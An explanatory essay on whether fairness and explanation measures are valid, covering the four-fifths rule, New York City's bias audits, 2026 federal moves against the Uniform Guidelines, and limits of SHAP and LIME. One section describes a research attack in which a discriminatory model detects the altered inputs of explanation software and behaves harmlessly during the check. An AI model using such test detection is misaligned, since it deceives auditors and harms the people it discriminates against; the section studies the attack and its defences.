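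Construct validity has been part of American hiring regulation for almost half a century, but an employer has to prove it only if its selection rates suggest adverse impact. Yet a good impact ratio is no evidence that a hiring test works. An employer who picked staff by lottery would, in the long run, select every group at about the same rate. The impact ratio would be close to 1, so the Guidelines would not require a validity study, even though a lottery measures nothing about the applicants. Hiring software that produces mostly noise would avoid a study for the same reason.

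### Small numbers and large ones

The ratio also doesn't account for how many people applied. Suppose ten people from each of two groups apply, and an employer hires three from one group and five from the other. The impact ratio is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60, well below the 0.80 threshold. But an employer who chose the eight at random would fail the test 65% of the time, because only an even split of four and four passes.

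Now suppose each group has 10,000 applicants, and the employer hires 4,500 from one and 5,000 from the other. The ratio is 0.90, which passes, although chance would almost never produce such a gap. The usual test divides the difference between the selection rates by its typical size under chance alone:

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. The example gives 0.05/0.00706, or about 7.1. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if *z* is beyond 1.96 in either direction, which would happen by chance alone about one time in 20. Chance alone would produce a *z* as large as 7.1 less than once in a hundred billion times. The gap also matters in practice, because another 500 people from the first group would have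 been hired at the higher rate.

| Selected in group 1 | Selected in group 2 | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (30%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0.60 | Fails | 0.9 |
| 4,500 of 10,000 (45%) | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 0.90 | Passes | 7.1 |
| 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 0.50 | Fails | 1.8 |
| 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 990 of 1,000 (99%) | 0.91 | Passes | 8.8 |
| 49,000 of 100,000 (49%) | 50,000 of 100,000 (50%) | 0.98 | Passes | 4.5 |

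Another weakness of the ratio is that it depends on which outcome one counts, as Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*. In the third row, selection rates of 1% and 2% give a ratio of 0.50, but the matching rejection rates of 99% and 98% give 0.99 when the smaller is divided by the larger. In the fourth row, the selection rates satisfy the rule. If "selected" means keeping one's job when a company lays people off, however, members of group 1 lose their jobs ten times as often as members of group 2.

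Significance tests have limits too. The one-percentage-point gap in the last row is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may be too small to matter. At a small firm, the test can easily miss a gap that does matter. If an employer selects 50% of one group and 40% of another, the ratio is exactly 0.8, but *z* doesn't reach 1.96 until each group has about 190 applicants. At selection rates of 10% and 8%, which give the same ratio, each group needs about 1,600. An investigator needs both measures because the ratio describes the size of a gap and *z* the strength of the evidence that it isn't due to chance.

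The Guidelines allow exceptions to the four-fifths rule. A difference in selection rates that falls short of the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged members of the group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive has made the applicant pool unusual. According to Watkins and colleagues, judges put more weight on significance tests than on the four-fifths rule, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. The rule is mainly useful to regulators who have many employers to check and little time for each.

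### A threshold without its context

Much of this disappeared when computer scientists adopted the rule. Watkins and colleagues examine an influential definition under which a dataset "has disparate impact" if

P(favourable outcome | minority group) / P(favourable outcome | majority group) ≤ 0.8

The formula looks like the Guidelines' rule but differs from it, and from the law behind it, in several ways.

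| | The Guidelines and US employment law | The software metric |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | The group selected most often | The majority group |
| Groups compared | Each race, sex or ethnic group | Two, minority and majority |
| Small samples | A reason to discount the result | Ignored |
| After a low ratio | Questions about cause, job-relatedness and alternatives | A verdict |
| Setting | Employment | Any favourable outcome |

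Title VII protects people in majority groups too, so changing the reference group matters whenever the majority has the lower selection rate. If an employer selects 20% of the majority and 30% of a minority, the software metric is 30/20, or 1.5, well above the 0.8 threshold. Under the Guidelines, the majority's impact ratio is 20/30, or 0.67, which is below the threshold.

Combining minority groups can hide a large gap in selection rates. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 white applicants, 30 of 50 Asian applicants and 15 of 50 Black applicants. If software puts all the applicants who aren't white in one group, that group's selection rate is 45%, compared with 50% for white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. When the groups are compared separately, the rate is 30% for Black applicants and 60% for Asian applicants, a ratio of 0.50.

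Calculating the ratio from a dataset also assumes that the people in it are the right ones to compare. Courts argue over this choice, which can decide the result. Watkins and colleagues give the example of women hired as firefighters to serve Brooklyn, whom a lawyer might compare with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Suppose a fire department hires 20 of 220 women who apply and 80 of 780 men. The selection rates are 9.1% and 10.3%, so the ratio is 0.89. But if the city has as many women as men, the ratio based on its population is 0.25. Comparing applicants is better for judging the department's test. Comparing residents would pick up recruitment that discourages women from applying, but also differences in who wants the job.

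The four-fifths threshold has even less support outside employment. Lending regulators in the United States may ask a bank to show that it chose the least discriminatory of the models that were profitable enough. A bank with a ratio of 0.85 could fail that test if an equally profitable model would have reached 0.95. Other countries' laws define indirect discrimination in their own ways, yet some AI governance tools recommend the American threshold there too.

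In the health-care case that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the four-fifths rule would have flagged adverse impact against White patients, because their selection rate was about 0.63 of Black patients' rate. Yet the product was passing over sicker Black patients.

Software can also calculate the ratio backwards if the user specifies the wrong outcome as favourable. COMPAS flagged 58.8% of Black defendants and 34.8% of white defendants. If a user enters being flagged as the favourable outcome, the software will return a ratio of 58.8/34.8, or 1.69, without a warning. If the favourable outcome is correctly entered as not being flagged, the rates are 41.2% and 65.2%, and the ratio is 0.63. In hiring, the favourable outcome is clearly being selected, so there was little need for the Guidelines to specify it.

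Watkins and colleagues conclude that the metric is irrelevant to a legal finding of disparate impact. They are right that the ratio cannot substitute for such a finding, but developers still have reason to calculate it. A ratio of 0.50 in a large sample is worth investigating, and the calculation takes only a few lines of code. Treating 0.8 as a target, however, can create legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court found that the city had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a suit, so discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination. An employer who adjusts its software by race until the ratio reaches 0.8 could face the same charge.

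### New York City writes the ratio into law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in effect since 2023, made impact ratios compulsory for automated hiring. An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates or employees (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). The law covers software whose score, classification or recommendation is used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" (quoted in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, 2024).

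The city's rules specify two versions of the ratio. For tools that select people or sort them into classes, the auditor compares selection rates in the usual way. For tools that give a score, the auditor calculates each group's *scoring rate*, the share of the group that scores above the whole sample's median, and divides it by the highest group's rate. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

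*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) notes that the ratio is a practical choice because an auditor can calculate it for a tool in everyday use without knowing who would have done the job well. But the paper calls the ratio a limited and misleading measure of fairness, since equal ratios don't show that the software judges qualifications accurately. It adds that much depends on the law's purpose. The ratio is of some use if the city wants applicants to know how a tool's results differ between groups, but it isn't enough to assure them that the tool is fair.

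Local Law 144 emphasizes disclosure. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, point out that it sets no threshold. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaching the law, though the result could lead to a lawsuit under other laws. Readers who know the four-fifths rule will probably treat 0.8 as a pass mark anyway.

The auditor excludes anyone whose sex or race is unknown and may exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though the audit must report how many people each exclusion affects. A percentage threshold is a poor way to identify groups that are too small to analyze. It allows the auditor to exclude a group of 150 from a set of 10,000 applicants, although 150 people are enough for a useful estimate, but not a group of three from a set of 100. Groups defined by both race and sex are the most likely to fall below 2%,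 because a racial group with 3% of applicants, half of them women, becomes two groups of 1.5%. The law also leaves out age and disability.

Pooling data from different employers can also hide disparities. The audit normally uses *historical data*, meaning records of the tool's actual use, and in some circumstances these records may come from other employers. Suppose two firms use the same product, and each has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The first selects 50 from A and 30 from B, and the second selects 30 from A and 50 from B. Each firm has a ratio of 0.60, but together they select 80 of 200 applicants from each group, so the pooled ratio is 1.0.

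### How a scoring rate can miss everything at the top

For tools that produce scores, the city first proposed comparing groups' average scores, then switched to comparing the share of each group scoring above the median. Filippi and colleagues, of the London company Holistic AI, argue that neither version can reliably detect bias, because an employer may set the cut-off at any score, not just the median.

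One of their theoretical examples has a group whose scores cluster in the middle and another whose scores are either very high or very low. A simplified version with 100 people in each group shows what happens:

- In group A, 50 people score 45 and 50 score 55.
- In group B, 50 people score 20 and 50 score 80.

The median for all 200 people is 50, halfway between 45 and 55. Half of each group scores above it, so the impact ratio is 1.0. The average score is 50 in both groups, so the calculation in the city's first proposal would also have shown no difference.

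| Who advances | Selection rate, group A | Selection rate, group B | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 50 people | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| The top 100 people | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| The top 150 people | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

If the employer interviews the top quarter of applicants, it invites only people from group B, and if it rejects only the bottom quarter, the people it rejects are also all from group B. The published ratio is calculated as if the employer advanced exactly half of the applicants, but for a popular job the real share may be one in fifty.

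Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements. One averages the impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, and the other is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Over the three cut-offs in the table, group A's ratios are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67, and group B's are 1, 1 and 0.5, which average 0.83. Each group reaches 0.8 at two of the three cut-offs, so the second measure would flag both groups if the required share were 0.8. Flagging both is reasonable here because which group is disadvantaged depends on the cut-off the employer chooses.

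However, averaging over cut-offs that nobody will use can understate a serious disparity at the cut-off the employer does use, or flag a disparity that occurs only at unused ones. The paper's formulas let the auditor give more weight to likely cut-offs, or all the weight to a single cut-off if the employer has already chosen it. With a single cut-off, the calculation becomes an ordinary comparison of the selection rates that the employer's actual decisions would produce.

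To see whether the problem arises in practice, the researchers obtained scores from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and advanced candidates who scored at least 50 out of 100. They had sex and ethnicity for most of the candidates, 77,460 people in all. They compared the median with the company's cut-off for each model and each characteristic, which gave 20 comparisons, and expected close agreement because 50 is in the middle of the scale. In four comparisons, the two thresholds led to different results under the four-fifths rule for at least one group. In three of those four, the company's cut-off produced a disparity that did not appear at the median. The data come from one company, and a stricter cut-off might produce more disagreement.

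An auditor can do more than the minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, written by people who carry out these audits, adds criteria on governance and risk assessment and treats them as prerequisites for a rigorous analysis of disparate impact. But the city's rules leave much to the auditor's judgement, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two audits of the same product could therefore differ considerably in what they examined and still report the same ratio.

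### Few published audits

A metric can inform applicants only if employers publish it. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their software assists decisions "substantially" enough for the law to apply, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether a firm broke the law, decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or doesn't use such a tool. This uncertainty also makes the published ratios hard to interpret as a group. An employer with an embarrassing result has more reason than others to conclude that the law doesn't apply, so the published results may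 be better than average.

The city's enforcement didn't resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the responsible city department had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance. Better statistics would have made little difference to that result, because a ratio can't help detect discrimination if nobody publishes or checks it.

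### The federal government turns against the rule

In 2026 the federal government moved to abandon the Uniform Guidelines, from which New York had taken its metric. On 9 June the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that the Guidelines were unconstitutional. Its main argument is that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who can be liable for unequal results alone will make decisions by race to avoid them. The opinion's leading example is New Haven's discarded exam. The government may not discriminate by race, and on this view it may not push employers to do so either.

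The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect practices that are likely to involve intentional discrimination, and it sets three limits:

- A practice needs only to be a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose, and tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related.
- The person complaining must show that the particular practice caused the disparity.
- The same person must also identify an alternative that has less impact and works equally well for the employer, taking cost into account.

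It also objects to the burden of proving validity. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study, and cites a 192-page manual that employers use to interpret them. The Justice Department presented the change as a way to let businesses hire based on performance.

This argument is partly right. A validation study is expensive, and a small employer with a poor ratio may find it cheaper to change whom it hires than to prove that its test works. But the employer can also look for a better test, and employers who respond to a disparity by discarding results without good evidence already face liability under *Ricci*. The proposed standard is also very weak, because accepting any selection method with a plausible connection to the job comes close to relying on face validity alone. Many products that score personality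 from a CV would look plausible enough to meet it.

A group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply on 1 July. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary of the dispute, reports their arguments. They say Title VII was never limited to intent, because it has always prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They add that Supreme Court decisions have applied both parts of the law without finding a conflict. They also say the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and that it offers no evidence that the Guidelines pressure employers into race-based decisions. They warn that disparate impact is one of the few legal reasons employers have to check automated hiring systems, and that the opinion would let employers use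 AI tools without validating them against job requirements.

The legal argument reflects a disagreement about the construct. A low impact ratio is a sensible first check if unlawful discrimination means an unjustified barrier, whatever its cause, but it is much weaker evidence if discrimination means probable intent, because unequal results have many other causes. The difference matters a great deal for software, which can produce unequal results that nobody intended. The developers who used medical costs to stand for medical need left race out of their model, and its unequal results could arise without anyone intending them. An employer whose hiring product had a similar flaw would face much less legal risk under the intent-based definition, at least until someone pointed out a better product that cost no more.

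### What remains

The federal retreat went beyond the opinion. On 30 June the EEOC rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action, and in October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants for criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

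The Guidelines themselves took longer. Ogletree, an employment law firm, listed rescinding them among ten actions on the EEOC's regulatory agenda and noted that an agenda does not change the law. Another firm, Seyfarth, reported that the commission had given very little explanation for the plan. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal then went to the White House for review.

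TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December to rescind the Guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule. TrustList is a minor website, and the vote needs confirmation from the EEOC or a major news organisation. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports a 2–1 vote that day on a different measure, but doesn't mention the Guidelines.

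The vote that NPR describes ended a requirement, in place since 1966, that large companies report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex by job category each year. The reports couldn't be used to calculate an impact ratio because they covered employees, not applicants, but investigators often looked at them first when deciding which employers to examine. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports raised constitutional problems and that companies had misused the data to favour some groups in hiring. Lucas said the agency could still subpoena figures during an investigation. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, answered that discrimination would become harder to prove. Earlier in the debate, Seyfarth reported, Kotagal had also said that employers need demographic data for their own disparate-impact analyses and validation studies.

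None of these steps repeals disparate impact. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel can't amend a statute, overrule the Supreme Court or bind the federal courts. The opinion still allows statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination and takes no position on age discrimination, where the Supreme Court also allows disparate-impact claims. Husch Blackwell advises employers to keep following the established framework, since applicants can still sue and state and local agencies can enforce their own laws. Local Law 144 doesn't depend on the Guidelines, so New York employers must keep publishing impact ratios. An employer whose hiring software rejects one group far more often than another may still have to convince a judge that the software is job-related, which will be difficult without evidence of what it measures.

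## Are the measures inside AI governance tools valid?

The four-fifths threshold has spread far beyond American hiring, partly through software that governments recommend for checking AI systems. In 2023, Kaye and Dixon surveyed AI governance tools for the World Privacy Forum, looking for that threshold and for SHAP and LIME, two popular methods of explaining a model's predictions. They considered all three unsuitable for many of their uses on AI systems. Of the 18 tools they examined in depth, seven mention, recommend or incorporate at least one of the three.

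The review began with more than 30 tools and related projects from governments, international bodies and others. Of these, 18 fully met the Forum's definition of an AI governance tool. An appendix names the seven and describes the findings for each.

| Tool | Measures found | What the tool does with them |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's standard bidding terms | LIME | Mentions it as a possible explanation method |
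| Inter-American Development Bank's data science handbook | Shapley values, the basis of SHAP | Covers them in a detailed workbook section |
| India's approach document on responsible AI | SHAP, LIME | Mentions both |
| Singapore's Veritas | Four-fifths rule, Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, SHAP, LIME | Refers to the rule and mentions the others |
| Singapore's AI Verify | SHAP, AI Fairness 360 | Includes SHAP in its software |
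| US Government Accountability Office's framework | AI Fairness 360 | Mentions it as guidance that agencies might consider |
| Catalogue of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | All of these except the rule by name, and others | Lists 15 entries that involve them |

Aequitas and AI Fairness 360 are free software packages for measuring fairness. Kaye and Dixon counted them because each draws on research that uses the 80% threshold.

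### What the 38% counts

The figure is based on mentions, which are a loose proxy for flaws. It includes the Government Accountability Office's framework because the framework mentions AI Fairness 360. That toolkit contains an algorithm whose documentation cites a 2015 paper that uses the threshold. An agency could follow the framework without calculating the ratio. The figure also includes Veritas, partly because of a document that says developers could use SHAP or LIME, but the same document warns that such techniques "may themselves introduce bias".

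The figure is much lower under a stricter definition that counts only tools that clearly give users working material for one of the measures. Going by the appendix, only AI Verify and the development bank's handbook do so, which is two of 18 (11%). Including the OECD's catalogue, which lists other people's software, makes it three. None of these figures shows how often anyone has used a measure wrongly.

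The catalogue's 15 entries need the same care, since they include SHAP and LIME more than once each, as well as Data Shapley. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, Data Shapley estimates how much each training example contributes to a model's performance. Data Shapley uses Shapley's formula but doesn't explain decisions about people, so evidence against SHAP as an explanation isn't necessarily evidence against Data Shapley.

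The count can also be too low because it covers only three measures. It leaves out tools that recommend other poor measures and questionnaires that name no measure.

With only 18 tools, each one accounts for 5.6 percentage points of the share. If they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 20% and 61%. The Forum instead chose tools from many regions to give a broad picture, so that range is only a rough guide to the uncertainty.

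Kaye and Dixon worded their finding accurately, but its meaning changed as people repeated it. VentureBeat reported that 38% of the tools "include 'faulty fixes'", and *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, by Andrews, states that more than a third "had critical flaws". Kaye also spoke of "faulty AI fixes" in the interview with Hendrix, but later explained there that the figure includes tools that merely mention the methods. Kaye added that much of the reviewed work was thoughtful and useful.

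Seven examples are enough to show that contested methods have reached official guidance, which was the Forum's main point. Whether that matters depends on how bad the methods are. The four-fifths ratio can at least be a useful first check of selection rates, but SHAP and LIME are meant to explain a model's predictions, which is harder.

### How SHAP divides a score

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) takes one prediction, finds how far it is from the average prediction, and divides that difference among the *features*, the facts that the model used. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for calculating how much each player contributes to a team's result.

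Suppose a bank's model gives the average applicant a risk score of 50, and the bank rejects anyone who scores 65 or more. One applicant scores 80. The model uses only income and postcode, so the software can run it with the applicant's own values, with typical values, and with a mixture:

- typical income, typical postcode: 50
- the applicant's income, typical postcode: 60
- typical income, the applicant's postcode: 50
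- the applicant's income and postcode: 80

Income alone adds 10 points, postcode alone adds nothing, and the two together add 30. This can happen if the model treats a low income as much riskier in some neighbourhoods than in others. How much credit each feature gets depends on which one the software adds first.

| Order | Credit to income | Credit to postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 | 20 |
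| Postcode first | 30 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 20 | 10 |

The averages are the *Shapley values*. For any number of features *n*, the formula for feature *i* is:

credit of *i* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* runs over every possible group of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in the group, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* keep the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly those features come before *i*. A model with 20 features has more than a million groups, so software usually estimates the credits from a sample of them.

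Suppose the applicant asks whether the bank would have approved the loan if the postcode had been typical. A clerk might subtract the postcode's SHAP credit of 10 points from the score of 80, get 70, and say no. But the model gives a score of 60 in that case, so the answer is yes. The credits are calculated correctly, but they only divide up the 30 points fairly, by one definition of fairness. They don't show what the score would be with a typical postcode.

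The credits also depend on which group the developer treats as typical. For example, a simpler model might add one point of risk for every £1,000 less that a person earns. If the developer compares an applicant who earns £30,000 with all applicants, who earn £40,000 on average, income gets a credit of 10 points. If the developer compares the same person with successful applicants, who earn £50,000 on average, the credit is 20 points. Both figures are right, but a reader needs to know which comparison the developer chose.

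### How LIME draws a line

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, dates from 2016. It replaces a complicated model with a simple one that behaves similarly for people who resemble the applicant. The Alan Turing Institute's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* describes the procedure, which has five steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's record.
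2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a simple formula, usually a straight line, to the weighted results.
5. Read the formula's coefficients as the influence of each feature.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write this as choosing the simple formula *g* that minimises

Σ *π*(*x*′) [*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′)]² + Ω(*g*)

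where *f* is the original model, *x*′ is an altered copy, *π* is the weight of that copy and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The common version of SHAP fits the same template, but it takes its weights from Shapley's theory, whereas LIME's designers chose theirs by rule of thumb.

LIME's explanation depends on how much the copies differ from the original. Suppose a model gives a risk score of 80 to everyone who earns less than £32,000 and 40 to everyone else, and the applicant earns £28,000. If the copies have incomes of £26,000 to £30,000, they all score 80, and LIME assigns income no influence. If they have incomes of £20,000, £24,000, £28,000, £32,000 and £36,000 and equal weights, the best-fitting straight line falls by three points for every extra £1,000. Neither result shows that earning £4,000 more would halve the applicant's score.

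LIME picks its copies at random, so a second run on the same decision can produce a different explanation, as Kaye and Dixon point out. That is a problem of reliability. A developer can make the explanation repeat exactly by having the software reuse the same random numbers, but this does not make the explanation more accurate.

### What is the explanation for?

Policies that call for explainable AI are meant to help different people. A case study in the OECD's catalogue, *Nvidia* (2023), presents SHAP as a tool for credit decisions and cites the OECD's goal that people affected by an outcome should be able to understand how the system reached it. Singapore's AI Verify framework focuses on the people who use a system to make decisions. Engineers also want explanations to help them find faults. An explanation that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another.

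| Policy goal | What someone needs to know | What SHAP or LIME can offer | A more direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | What would have changed the outcome? | A rough hint, which may be wrong | Change the fact and run the model again |
| Debugging | Does the model rely on something it should ignore? | A list of features to investigate | Vary the suspect feature across many cases |
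| Oversight | Does the system treat people unlawfully or unsafely? | Little, if the provider might be dishonest | Compare its decisions about real people |

The natural alternative for contesting a decision is a *counterfactual explanation*. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* describes it as an answer to what the applicant would need to change to be approved. In the bank example, one counterfactual is "with a typical postcode, the score would have been 60". This helps in challenging the bank's use of postcodes but is less useful as advice, since few people can move house to get a loan.

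Even a correct explanation is useful only if people understand it. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools couldn't accurately say what the values meant. Some trusted the tools partly because the tools were popular. Loan applicants and judges are unlikely to understand the values any better.

### Opposite models with the same explanation

The bank example shows that SHAP can mislead about one applicant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result, which covers every explanation method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the credits it gives to features add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. It is *linear* if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature's credit depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients,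 another widely used method, have both properties.

A model with one feature is enough to show the difficulty. The applicant earns £30,000, and the comparison group has four people with other incomes. The table gives the risk scores under two models.

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 40 | 40 |
| £29,000 | 65 | 55 |
| **£30,000 (the applicant)** | **60** | **60** |
| £31,000 | 55 | 65 |
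| £40,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Average of the other four | 50 | 50 |
| SHAP credit for income | +10 | +10 |

With one feature, completeness fixes the credit at 60 − 50, or 10 points, under both models. But a £1,000 increase in income would lower the applicant's risk score under model A and raise it under model B. Nobody could tell from the credit which model the bank was using. The slope of each model at £30,000 would distinguish them, which is why Bilodeau and colleagues find that simpler methods are often more reliable for questions about small changes.

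They treat the user's task as a statistical test. Suppose an auditor has to say whether risk rises or falls with income near some applicant, using only the credits. *Sensitivity* is the auditor's chance of recognising a model in which it rises, and *specificity* the chance of recognising one in which it falls. For reasonably flexible models, the theorem implies that in the worst case

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

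An auditor who ignored the credits and tossed a coin would also score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The same limit applies to testing whether a model reacts to a feature at all. A credit of zero doesn't mean the feature has no effect, although researchers sometimes read it that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria didn't affect patients' survival.

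The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that no reading of SHAP's credits is safe for every model in a large class, but real models may be better behaved than the worst ones. For linear models, most methods like SHAP give the right answer. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory, for a family of polynomial models, and in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. Anyone relying on the credits therefore needs some reason to think that their model is one of the easy cases.

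An alternative to relying on explanations is to run the model on many varied inputs and observe how its output changes. Suppose a model that reads X-rays reacts to a hospital's watermark in only 5% of the variations a tester might try. A hundred random trials would have only about a 0.6% chance of missing the reaction entirely (0.95^100). But the tester needs access to the model, which patients and loan applicants rarely have, so a right to an explanation may help them little unless someone is required to run the test for them.

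### Explanations that hide discrimination

A developer debugging a model wants to find its faults, but regulators can't always assume that a company does. Slack and colleagues therefore tested whether a dishonest company could use a discriminatory model and produce explanations that hide the discrimination.

Their trick relies on the altered copies that LIME and SHAP both create. Many of these copies don't look like real people. SHAP might combine an 18-year-old's age with a 50-year-old's criminal record, for example. The researchers trained a detector to tell real records from altered ones, then built a model with two parts:

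- if the record looks real, use the discriminatory rule;
- if it looks altered, use a harmless rule.

The model discriminates against real people but does not discriminate during most of the explanation software's test, much as a car can be programmed to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly until it ends.

Slack and colleagues tried this with data on 6,172 COMPAS defendants, crime rates in 1,994 American communities, and 1,000 German loan applicants. They used 90% of each dataset to build the models and the rest to test them. The discriminatory rule used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. In the COMPAS data, it marked all Black defendants, and nobody else, as high-risk. The harmless rule used features unrelated to race in the first two datasets and the size of repayments relative to income in the loan data. Standard versions of LIME and SHAP produced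 explanations that hid the discrimination in all three cases.

A simple count of outcomes by race would have exposed the discrimination. Among real defendants, the share not marked as high-risk was 0% for Black people and 100% for everyone else, an impact ratio of zero. That ratio, one of the Forum's three suspect measures, would have detected what the other two missed. The trick can't easily defeat such a count, because the count uses the records of the real people the company wants the model to discriminate against.

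The experiment shows that a company could do this, but it isn't evidence that any company has. Researchers have since worked on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025), which revisits the attack on the COMPAS data. Better defences would make the trick harder, but they wouldn't help with the problem Bilodeau and colleagues identified, which can arise even when everyone is honest.

### When two explanations disagree

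If two methods measure the same construct, they should broadly agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. The paper calls for principled ways to decide which explanation to trust, since practitioners had little basis for choosing.

Some of the disagreement arises because "importance" has several meanings, so the applicant with a score of 80 can get three different correct answers from the same model.

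| Meaning of importance | Income | Postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points the feature adds on its own | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Points lost if only this feature becomes typical | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Only the Shapley values satisfy completeness, because they add up to the 30-point difference between the applicant and the average. Only the last row contains the answer to the applicant's question about the postcode. Choosing a method before deciding what its results should mean is the same mistake as measuring "fairness" before saying which kind.

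Other disagreements come from error, such as that caused by LIME's random sampling or by too small a sample for SHAP. More computing reduces sampling error but would not change the table above, so the two kinds of disagreement need different remedies.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models to make their explanations agree more closely, which would spare developers some confusion. But agreement is weak evidence of validity if the model has been trained to produce it, so developers would still have to check the explanations against the model's behaviour.

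### The case for limited use

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* also gives the most modest defence of these methods. It takes no side on their wider value and treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. On this view, a SHAP chart lists features the model may be using, which the developer can then test. If a watermark gets a large credit in a model that reads X-rays, the developer can edit the watermark out and see whether the diagnosis changes. Ruling out a feature this way takes an hour or two. The greater danger is that a small credit falsely reassures the developer, so they should still test any feature that would be a serious problem if the model used it.

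The methods also have the practical advantage of working on any type of model without access to its inner workings, which helps an organisation that bought its software from a vendor. SHAP is a valid way to divide a prediction among features if that division is what someone wants. For instance, a bank might want a breakdown of each risk score in which the parts always add up to the total.

For high-stakes decisions, some researchers would avoid the problem by using a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a points system. Kaye and Dixon quote the advice that "interpretable models should be used if possible" instead of explanations of opaque ones. A bank with a points system can show an applicant exactly how many points each answer lost and what a different answer would have scored. The advice is less useful where no readable model performs well enough, as may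 happen with images. A readable model can also predict the wrong thing. For example, a points system trained on medical costs could give sicker patients a lower priority, even though people can see how it calculated each score.

### Changes since the review

At the end of 2023, Pam Dixon told VentureBeat that concentrated effort could bring meaningful improvements within six months. Karine Perset, who led the OECD's working party on AI governance, told Andrews that the organisation agreed with the Forum's concerns but couldn't vet every tool in its catalogue. It was working on a way for people to report problems with particular entries.

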